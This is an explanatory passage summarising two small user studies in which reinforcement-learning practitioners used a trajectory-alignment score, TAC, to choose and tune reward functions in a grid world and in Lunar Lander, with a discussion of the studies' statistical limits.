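A similarity measure can be useful to a designer even if it doesn't predict policy success precisely. Muslimani and colleagues tested this for TAC, which compares a reward's ranking of trajectories with a person's. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of finished reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent must find food and water. They could watch videos of 12 trajectories and see how an expert had supposedly ranked them.

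Participants chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and this ranking, and 93% of the time when they also saw the TAC of each reward. The improvement was statistically significant, and participants found the task less demanding with the TAC. However, the ranking was based on the time the agent spent without hunger, which was also the measure of policy performance. Real experts may rank trajectories less consistently, and the study didn't count the time needed to produce a ranking.

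Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In a later study, Muslimani and colleagues had another 11 practitioners adjust the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. One of the researchers had picked the better video clip in each pair by hand, so the preferences no longer came from the performance measure. All participants could see whether their reward agreed with each preference, and six also saw the TAC. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time in the group that saw the TAC and 20% in the other group.

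The researchers tested each reward over 125 episodes, but the comparison is between six people and five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 points, and the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both studies compared people with and without the score. Neither study tested whether a modest rise in TAC, for example from 0.85 to 0.90, leads to a better policy, or whether TAC would help people choose between rewards written by a language model from an instruction.
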